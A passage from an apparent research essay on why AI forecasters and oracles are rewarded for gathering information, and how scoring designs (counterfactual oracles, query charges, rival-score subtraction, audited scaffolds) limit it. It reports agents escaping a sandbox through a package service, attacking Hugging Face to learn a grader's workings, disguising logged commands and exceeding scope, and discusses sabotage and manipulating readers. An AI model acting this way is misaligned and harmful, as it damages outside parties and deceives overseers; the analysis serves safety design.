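- Nobody has chosen the data or the initial beliefs in order to steer the result.
- Developers can reliably separate facts from claims. Bengio and colleagues specify what this process must achieve, but don't provide an algorithm for it.
- The harm requires many coordinated errors, or very large ones.
- A perfect predictor would itself be safe behind the guardrail, even after many answers whose small risks might add up.

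The assumption about coordinated errors limits how far the bound applies to information gathering. Reading somebody's medical file could take a single step, whereas taking over a data centre might require a long series of deceptions.

### Forecasters trained on their own searches

Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that a competitive AI system would have to run experiments, gather information and ask questions. They would give these jobs to a separate program whose rules people can inspect. The predictor could use the results as evidence, but training must not teach it to steer the world through its requests for information.

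They warn that training the predictor on live interaction, with feedback from the results, "leaves the setting analyzed here". The case for a small *C* depends on training having no information about the consequences of the predictor's actions, which live interaction supplies. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, contrast Scientist AI with current frontier models on this point.

The forecasting systems described earlier differ in how far they depart from this setting:

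| System | Who chooses the evidence? | Can training reward a useful search? | Were the outcomes still open? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scientist AI's predictor (proposed) | A separate program | No | The training data is fixed |
| Future-as-Label | The researchers | No | No |
| AlphaBet | The model | Yes | No |
| FutureWorld | The model | Yes | Yes |

AlphaBet learned from a fixed archive of news, but it chose what to read, and its training could reinforce useful searches, so the objection that gradient descent never rewards collecting more data doesn't apply to it. FutureWorld's agents, by contrast, searched the live internet while the outcomes were still open.

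Training now produces models that search in certain ways because those ways led to higher scores. The argument about oracles requires something stronger, a general aim of being accurate. A model can acquire a habit of running useful searches without that aim, and the habit alone wouldn't lead it to break into a database if it had never tried anything similar. But these forecasters start out as language models trained on text about hacking, persuasion and sensors. If further training gives one of them the general aim, it could devise harmful methods it has never practised.

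### Harmful ways of finding out

An oracle confined to a computer would have to escape or get people to act for it before it could turn the planet into hardware. Yudkowsky doubts that confinement would be enough, partly because the oracle could manipulate the people who read its answers.

Lu and Bengio describe a 2026 case in which AI agents escaped confinement and did harm while seeking information. OpenAI was testing the agents on cybersecurity challenges that required each agent to exploit a software flaw to obtain a secret code. The agents found a way to calculate the codes without exploiting the flaws, but they believed that an automated grader would check their activity records and reject codes obtained this way. They had reached the internet through a service meant only for installing software packages, and about 700 of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face, mainly to learn how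 the grader worked and make their results look legitimate.

The grader checked only whether the codes were correct, so there was no check to evade. The attack still made sense given what the agents believed, because the value of information depends on what an agent believes before obtaining it. The case shows that current agents can find harmful ways to learn about whatever determines their scores, even when developers have tried to confine them. It doesn't show that a prediction reward would lead to the same behaviour, since these agents were not making forecasts.

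### Whether harm costs the system anything

The Brier formula has no term for harm to other people, but a developer can add a penalty for it. Information can raise the expected Brier reward on a single yes-or-no question by at most 0.25, so a penalty above 0.25 would outweigh any possible gain if it were certain to be applied. But penalties are rarely certain. If the developer detects one harmful act in ten, the penalty must exceed 2.5, and the agent can also gain by avoiding detection. Some of OpenAI's agents developed ways to make an activity record show one command when they had run another. About 7% of the agents that investigators examined had tested this on a small scale.

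A harmful act can also help with more than one question. A stolen database that helped with 1,000 forecasts could be worth up to 250 in total, so a penalty based on one forecast would be far too small.

Developers also train models to avoid harmful actions, and this training can deter such actions even when a task rewards only accuracy. Lu and Bengio describe tests in which Anthropic's models entered real companies' systems after being told they were in a simulation. An older model continued after recognising that its target was probably real, while a newer model stopped once it recognised this. During the OpenAI tests, one agent noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, but continued because other agents were doing it. Some current models take harm into account, but not reliably enough to rule out the danger.

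### Checking without end

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an AI whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. After making them, it can't be completely certain that it has counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification, so it keeps counting and inspecting them. It might also build more and more computers to look for mistakes in its own reasoning. If checking has no downside for the AI, even a tiny chance of error is a reason to continue.

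A forecaster who is nearly certain that the pump will run is in a similar position. This table shows the most that further information could add to the expected reward:

| Believed chance of failure | Brier reward | Log score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.056 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.000015 |

The possible gain from checking never quite reaches zero, but even a small deduction from the reward is enough to stop the checking. If a conclusive check reduces the reward by 0.001, it stops being worthwhile once the believed chance of failure falls below about one in 1,000 under the Brier reward, or one in 10,000 under the log score. But if the factory pays for the electricity and doesn't deduct the bill from the reward, the forecaster loses nothing by running more computers. A deadline also helps, because checking the pump can't improve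 a forecast after it has been submitted.

Bostrom's reasoning applies to an agent that calculates expected rewards precisely. Trial and error would rarely teach a model to keep checking like this. If the chance of failure were one in a million, AlphaBet's 63,440 training attempts would probably never include a case in which an extra check revealed a coming failure.

A forecaster can also be uncertain and still gain nothing from looking further. If what happens to the pump depends on a lightning strike that nobody can yet foresee, no observation available today will improve the forecast, and only influencing the outcome would raise the expected score.

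Most forecasters are far from certain, so they have plenty of reason to keep gathering information even without the endless checking Bostrom describes. In the Forecast-Dojo tests, even the market's prices were well short of perfect accuracy.

An oracle that plans for many future questions also has much more reason to turn large amounts of matter into hardware. Suppose a new computer would raise an oracle's expected reward by 0.0001 per question. An oracle that expected a million questions and cared about the total would value the computer at 100, while one that cared only about the current question would value it at 0.0001.

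## Ways to limit the incentive

No strictly proper scoring rule can make a forecaster indifferent to information, so a designer who wants less investigation has to outweigh the incentive or remove the forecaster's means of acting on it. Some of the best-known proposals instead stop forecasters from influencing outcomes, and most of these leave the reward for learning unchanged.

### Paying less for accuracy

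If the factory multiplies the Brier reward by *k*, perfect knowledge of the pump is worth 0.21*k*, and perfect knowledge on any yes-or-no question is worth at most 0.25*k*. With *k* at 0.01, the inspection is worth 0.0021, so a forecaster who would lose 0.01 by inspecting the pump won't do it. The value of wrecking the pump also falls from 0.21 to 0.0021.

That limit applies to only one question. A fault database that settled the question for 1,000 similar pumps would be worth 2.1 even at this reduced rate. A long horizon weakens the limit in the same way. If a sensor would settle the pump question every month, and the forecaster values each month's reward 1% less than the previous month's, the sensor is worth 0.21*k* / (1 − 0.99) = 21*k*. When *k* is 0.01, that is 0.21, the same as a single inspection was worth before the factory cut the reward.

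Scaling the reward by *k* deters the forecaster from an action only if the action has some downside for the forecaster. Otherwise, the action remains worthwhile at any positive *k*. Scaling therefore discourages actions that are burdensome for the forecaster, which may not be the harmful ones. For example, copying somebody's medical file could be one of the easiest things it can do.

Scaling the reward by a factor *k* may not limit the incentive for a model in training, because the model may have nothing to weigh the reward against. The usual version of the method that trained AlphaBet divides each score by the spread of scores in its group. If the developers reward only accuracy, *k* cancels out and scaling has no effect.

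Where scaling does work, the factory loses the accuracy the abandoned tests would have added, and the forecaster has less reason to report carefully.

### Charging for queries

Deducting reward for each query does not weaken the penalty for a careless report. However, it affects only the actions that someone has assigned a deduction to.

Suppose the factory deducts 0.10 from the forecaster's reward for each technician's visit. A conclusive inspection then brings a net gain of 0.11. If the mechanic's private messages would also settle the question, and there is no deduction for reading them, they bring 0.21. The deduction for the harmless inspection therefore gives the forecaster a reason to prefer the messages, where before it had none.

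In principle, the penalty for each action could equal the harm that action does to everyone, measured in the same units as the reward. The forecaster would then investigate only when the gain in score exceeded the harm. But somebody has to list the actions in advance and notice when the forecaster takes one, and the most worrying actions may be ones nobody listed.

Charges also reduce accuracy. A charge of 0.10 stops the strong pump test because the test would raise the expected Brier reward by only 0.089, from 0.79 to 0.879. If the test is harmless, the factory loses that accuracy without preventing any harm.

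### Ignoring small improvements

A coarse reward treats similar forecasts alike, so a small improvement may not increase the reward. The guessing reward is an extreme case, since it distinguishes only "fails" from "runs". A milder version keeps the Brier reward but accepts only five reports: 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The forecaster does best by choosing the report nearest their belief.

After one weak test, the pump forecaster's probability is either 0.39 or 0.22. The nearest permitted report is 0.3 in both cases, so the test doesn't raise the forecaster's expected reward. Two weak tests can move the probability to 0.49 or 0.16, which is far enough to change the report.

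| Investigation | Gain with any report allowed | Gain with five reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One weak test | 0.0071 | 0 |
| Two weak tests | 0.0139 | 0.0128 |
| Strong test | 0.089 | 0.087 |
| Conclusive inspection | 0.21 | 0.20 |

The coarse reward gives a forecaster who can run only one weak test no incentive to run it. But a forecaster who plans to run two keeps more than nine-tenths of the incentive, and the incentive for drastic checks hardly changes. The factory also can no longer tell a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.22 from one who believes it is 0.39, even though a spare part might be worth ordering in only one of those cases.

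### Trying to flatten the reward

A more ambitious idea is to remove the part of the reward that comes from knowing more. An honest forecaster with belief *p* expects a reward of G(*p*), so the designer could subtract G of the reported belief. Honest forecasters would then expect a reward of zero whatever they knew, so they would gain nothing by learning.

Unfortunately, they would also stop being honest. Under the flattened Brier reward, a forecaster who believes *p* and reports *q* expects

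expected reward = (2*q* − 1)(*p* − *q*).

A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.8 earns nothing by reporting it honestly. The best report is 0.65, which earns 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045. In general, the best report is *p*/2 + 1/4, halfway between the belief and one half. The pump forecaster would report 0.4.

Flattening doesn't remove the reward for learning either. A forecaster who makes the best report expects a reward of ½(*p* − ½)², which is half the ordinary Brier curve minus a constant. Every signal is therefore worth half as much as before, so the strong test is worth 0.045 and the inspection 0.105.

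The designer could recover the true belief by doubling the report and subtracting one half. After that correction, the scheme is the Brier reward with *k* equal to one half. Subtracting nine times G would compress all reports into the range from 0.45 to 0.55 and be equivalent to setting *k* to 0.1.

The forecaster can avoid the subtraction by changing its report, because the amount subtracted depends on what it reports. If the designer instead subtracts an amount the forecaster can't affect, the reports stay honest, but the forecaster still gains just as much from learning.

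### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, wanted to stop an oracle from using its answers to manipulate the people who read them. They proposed the counterfactual oracle. After it answers, a random draw usually shuts it down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer. Occasionally the draw produces an "erasure" instead. Nobody ever reads the answer, and an automated system waits for the outcome and scores it. The reward is

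reward = *I* × score,

where *I* is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. The oracle can earn a reward only when it has no readers, so it gains nothing by influencing them. Under a strictly proper score, its best answer is the probability the event would have if nobody saw the forecast.

A prediction of what would happen if nobody read it is different from what readers usually want, which is a prediction of what will happen once they have read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. The network learned to predict profits with almost no error when its predictions went unread, but the predictions people read stayed wrong. For a company that would have made 6, the network should predict 6, and the company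 then makes 7.8 if people read the prediction, whereas a prediction of 10.5 would have come true.

The oracle still gains by investigating before it answers. If one answer in 100 is erased, the strong pump test is worth 0.00089 and a conclusive inspection is worth 0.0021. These values are the same as when *k* is 0.01, and they grow in the same way if one discovery helps with many questions.

Using a counterfactual oracle removes one incentive to gather information, which is the incentive to learn how people react to forecasts. An ordinary forecaster predicting a bank run could gain by studying depositors' reactions, but a counterfactual oracle could not, because depositors never see the forecasts that earn it a reward. This matters if the main worry is that a forecaster will learn how to manipulate its audience.

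The design also gives the oracle new things to gain from controlling. With a reward of one minus the Brier score, an honest pump forecast gets an average reward of 0.79 after an erasure and zero otherwise. An oracle that could force an erasure would raise its expected reward from 0.0079 to 0.79. It could also gain by manipulating the automated scoring system, which Armstrong and O'Rourke assume it can't do. They also limit the oracle to questions the system can settle. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if people still test the treatment after an erasure.

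The oracle must also maximize the expected reward from only one draw at a time. In the earlier example, the forecaster exaggerates on Monday so that the mechanic will inspect the pump before Tuesday's report. With a separate one-in-100 draw for each day, exaggerating lowers Monday's expected reward by 0.0009 and raises Tuesday's by about 0.0021, so an oracle that adds up both rewards has an incentive to exaggerate. Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid this by ending the episode at shutdown and using a new oracle for the next question.

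*Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Stuart_Armstrong, 2019), a later forum post, extended the idea to an AI that can act in the world. The designer chooses a route of influence to ban, such as the AI's influence over the process that teaches it its goals. The AI then picks the action with the highest expected score, but it calculates that score as if everything on the banned route would happen as it would under some default action.

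Armstrong didn't apply this to information gathering, but a designer could make the forecaster ignore any effect that test results have on its reward. The forecaster would then judge every test as if the result would stay hidden, and would have no reason to make a conclusive inspection or to run the stress test that breaks 10% of sound pumps. The test that breaks 80% would still raise its expected reward, as would replacing the seal, unless the designer also made it ignore effects that come through the pump's condition.

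Unlike the changes to the scoring formula, this would remove the reason to run a test for its result. The forecaster could still make honest use of any result it hadn't sought. The factory would lose all the accuracy gained from tests the forecaster chooses to run, including harmless ones. The method also requires a forecaster that actually calculates its choices this way and a designer who can identify every route that matters.

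### Subtracting a rival's score

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2025) makes forecasters compete to address a problem that arises when someone uses forecasts to choose between actions. In his example, a hospital is deciding whether to give extra care to a patient who has a 90% chance of dying without it and 20% with it.

If the forecaster honestly reports both numbers, the hospital gives the care and the forecaster expects a Brier reward of 0.84. If the forecaster instead claims that the patient has a 95% chance of dying with the care, the hospital withholds it. The forecaster's other prediction, a 90% chance of dying without the care, is then correct and has an expected reward of 0.91. The lie raises the expected reward because the patient's probable death without the care is easier to predict than their probable survival with it.

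Hudson's solution is to ask two or more forecasters and give each one

reward = own score − average score of the others.

The two forecasters' rewards add up to zero. If both predict honestly, each expects zero whether or not the patient gets the care, so neither gains by steering the hospital towards the more predictable outcome. The hospital must also follow a suitable decision rule, such as believing the more favourable prediction for each option. Under that rule, a forecaster who claims 95% while the other says 20% fails to prevent the care and loses 0.56.

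Hudson proves that the hospital always chooses its preferred action when the forecasters are in equilibrium, meaning that none can gain by changing only their own report. He tested the idea in a toy environment that rewarded manipulation. Models trained on the competitive reward didn't learn to manipulate. Training on it also stopped manipulation in models that had already learned it, and did so faster and more completely than removing the reward for manipulation.

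The theorem assumes that every forecaster already knows the true probabilities, which leaves nothing to investigate. Without that assumption, the incentive to learn is the same as before. Suppose two forecasters both believe that the pump has a 0.30 chance of failing. If one secretly runs the strong test, that forecaster's expected score rises from 0.79 to 0.879 while the rival's stays at 0.79, a gain of 0.089 over the rival. If the rival has already run the test, the first forecaster is 0.089 behind and gains 0.089 by running it too.

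Both will therefore run the test if it costs each of them 0.05. Their scores cancel, and each ends up 0.05 worse off than if neither had run it. The factory gets two well-informed forecasters without paying a net reward. This may appeal to a designer who wants investigation, but it doesn't help one who wants less of it.

Some prediction markets use a similar subtraction. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (2018) describes a design by Hanson in which each trader replaces the market's current prediction and receives the new prediction's score minus the old one's. The trader can't change the old prediction's score, so the subtraction doesn't change the incentive to predict honestly or the value of learning more. But traders can see the current prediction, so they may not need to repeat a test whose result it already reflects.

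Competition also gives forecasters a reason to keep one another ignorant. Persuading a rival to report 0.5 instead of 0.3 raises a forecaster's expected reward by 0.04, but wouldn't change it under an ordinary Brier reward. If the rival is a market, a forecaster might try to distort its price. An updated version of *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) cites evidence from Rasooly and Rozzi that manipulated prices can persist for 60 days, especially in markets with few traders.

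Secretly controlling the outcome also becomes more rewarding, as it does under a reward for beating the market. A forecaster who wrecks the pump and reports 1 scores 0.49 more than a rival who still reports 0.30, whereas doing the same under the ordinary reward gains 0.21. Hudson's result rules this out only because it assumes that all the forecasters know what will happen.

### Paying for good outcomes

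Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, address sabotage by forecasters. In their example, a company runs a prediction market on whether a product will launch successfully, and an employee could profit by making the launch fail. They call a mechanism principal-aligned if it gives forecasters no reason to take actions that harm the principal, the person paying for the forecasts. In their model, forecasters report first and may act afterwards.

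In the pump example, a forecaster who reports a 0.8 chance of failure under the ordinary Brier reward receives 0.96 if the pump fails and 0.36 if it runs, and so has a reason to break it. If the factory adds a bonus of 1 whenever the pump runs, the forecaster receives 0.96 if it fails and 1.36 if it runs. No report then earns more if the pump fails than if it runs. The scoring rule is still strictly proper because the bonus doesn't depend on the report.

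The bonus also doesn't depend on what the forecaster knows, so it doesn't affect the value of an inspection that leaves the pump unchanged. The table compares the designs for a forecaster who can also act in the factory before choosing a report.

| How the factory pays | Conclusive inspection | Replacing the seal | Wrecking the pump |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary Brier reward | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
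| Scored only after a one-in-100 erasure | 0.0021 | 0.0019 | 0.0021 |
| Minus the score of an unsuspecting rival | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.49 |
| Plus 1 if the pump runs | 0.21 | 0.47 | −0.49 |

The bonus makes sabotage a net loss for the forecaster, but the forecaster can still gain from some destructive tests. With a bonus of 1, the stress test that breaks 10% of sound pumps lowers the chance of collecting the bonus from 0.70 to 0.63, which reduces the expected reward by 0.07. Knowing the answer adds 0.21, for a net gain of 0.14. The forecaster gains from the test as long as it breaks fewer than 30% of sound pumps, and deterring the 10% version would take a bonus of more than 3. No bonus of this kind discourages harm that doesn't affect the pump, such as reading the mechanic's messages.

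This protection costs the principal money but doesn't reduce accuracy, and the cost grows with the number of forecasters. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) explains that when each trader in a market pays the previous one's score, the principal's net payment is only the score of the final prediction. But a trader who moves the forecast probability of a pump failure from 0.3 to 0.8 gains 0.45 if the pump fails and loses 0.55 if it runs. To remove that trader's interest in a failure, the principal must offer a bonus of 1 if the pump runs, and ten traders in the same position would need ten such bonuses. Shi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a principal-aligned mechanism costs more than an ordinary one by a factor proportional to the number of forecasters.

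### Limiting what the forecaster can reach

Limiting a forecaster's access reduces the ways it can investigate without changing its reward. In the strictest version, the forecaster receives a fixed file of evidence and cannot look for more.

How much this reduces accuracy depends on the file. All the models in the Forecast-Dojo tests did worse without research tools, but AlphaBet forecast almost as well from articles it had already found as when it did its own research. A good file can therefore replace live research almost completely, though a person or a system still has to compile it.

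A query budget limits how many queries the forecaster can make, but not what each query involves. Four weak pump tests, scheduled in advance, are worth about 0.027 together, far less than one conclusive inspection. A forecaster with a single query will therefore choose the most revealing one available, however intrusive it is. A budget is safer when combined with a list of permitted queries. Afifi and colleagues combined their limit of three searches with a filter on what the searches could return.

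The budget also shouldn't grow when the forecaster claims to be unsure. Otherwise, the forecaster could exaggerate its uncertainty to get an inspection, much as it could distort Monday's report. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) studies a more general conflict, in which a principal rewards accuracy and also uses the report to decide what to approve. In that setting, the approval rule that is best for the principal removes the incentive to report honestly.

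Short episodes remove the reward for actions that help only after the episode ends. With the full Brier reward, the monthly sensor is worth 21 to the long-term forecaster but only 0.21 to one whose episode ends after the first month. Actions that help within the episode are still rewarded.

AlphaBet's training offers some evidence of this effect and its drawback. The version that carried notes between dates did no better than the version without them, possibly because training rewarded each forecast date separately. Rewarding dates separately would also discourage a model from planting a sensor to improve next month's forecast.

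Armstrong and O'Rourke also require short episodes for their second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, which can choose only from a short list of answers. Over a longer episode, it might give a series of answers that were harmless separately but dangerous together. The list restricts what the oracle can tell people but doesn't stop it from gathering information. An oracle that can answer only "fails" or "runs" and is rewarded for being right has the same incentives as under the guessing reward, where a conclusive inspection is worth 0.30. A five-bit answer allows 32 different probabilities, which is enough to restore nearly all of the Brier reward's incentive to investigate.

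### Giving the search to separate code

In the Scientist AI design, the predictor takes no part in gathering evidence. A separate, audited program, which Bengio and colleagues call a scaffold, gathers the evidence and passes it to the predictor only as part of a question. For example, the scaffold might run the strong pump test and then query the predictor for the probability that the pump will fail, given that the test flagged it.

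The predictor answers 0.66, and nothing in its training rewards it for somebody having run the test. It also keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder to distort one answer to get better evidence for the next. New documents first go through the process that separates claims from facts. The safety theorem covers only the predictor, not any scaffolds people might build around it.

An earlier version of the plan, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), warns that a scaffold can turn a harmless predictor into an agent. A program could repeatedly query the predictor about what an agent would do to achieve some goal, and then do it. A scaffold could gather evidence the same way, by using the predictor to estimate how much each available test would improve the forecast and then running the most useful one. This code isn't trained, but it behaves like a forecaster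 with a prediction reward because its programmers have written that reward as a rule. Auditors can read the rule and forbid particular tests, which they couldn't easily do with a neural network, but they still have to work out which tests to forbid.

Bengio and colleagues also allow a trained component to choose which tools to use. It should be judged by how much it improves the predictor's training objective, not by its effect on the world. That objective measures how far the predictor is from the correct probabilities given the evidence it already has. On a strict reading, it rewards better calculation but not new observations. Before anyone tests the pump, the correct answer is 0.30, and a component that helps the predictor reach 0.30 has fully succeeded. It would have no incentive to run the test, although it could still have an incentive to acquire more computing power.

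A component meant to find new evidence needs a measure of success other than the accuracy of the final forecasts. If its developers reward it for that accuracy, they move the incentive from the predictor to the component that chooses the tests. The strong pump test is then worth 0.089 to that component, as it was to the original forecaster.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a variant for scientific research, in which a trained network estimates the expected information gain of each experiment and the system samples experiments according to those estimates. If it sampled in exact proportion to them, it would choose the conclusive pump inspection 71% of the time, the strong test 27% and the weak test 2%. It would be just as likely to choose a destructive inspection as a harmless one that revealed the same amount, unless some other rule excluded destructive inspections.

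Moving the incentive can still be useful. GPT-5.6 Terra forecast better from the articles AlphaBet found than AlphaBet did when it handled both the search and the forecast, so separating the two jobs doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. In a Scientist AI system, a predictor with no stake in the search could also judge whether a proposed test was too harmful, whereas a single agent trained to do both jobs would be judging its own plans.

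The separation also gives people a place to keep records. *Before Agents Decide* (2026) proposes scaffolding that helps language-model agents find or create the evidence they need and makes that evidence auditable. The scaffolding is meant to make agents more reliable, not to restrain them. Auditors worried about harm would also need a record of what the agent did to get the evidence.

A trained searcher would also tend to exploit the mistakes of whatever checks its proposals. Suppose the predictor wrongly approves 1% of harmful tests and its errors are independent. A searcher that proposed 100 harmful tests would have a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. If that test improved the forecast, training would make similar proposals more likely. Stopping the searcher after three rejections would reduce the chance to 3%, but it would also end some harmless searches because the predictor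 had wrongly rejected their proposals.
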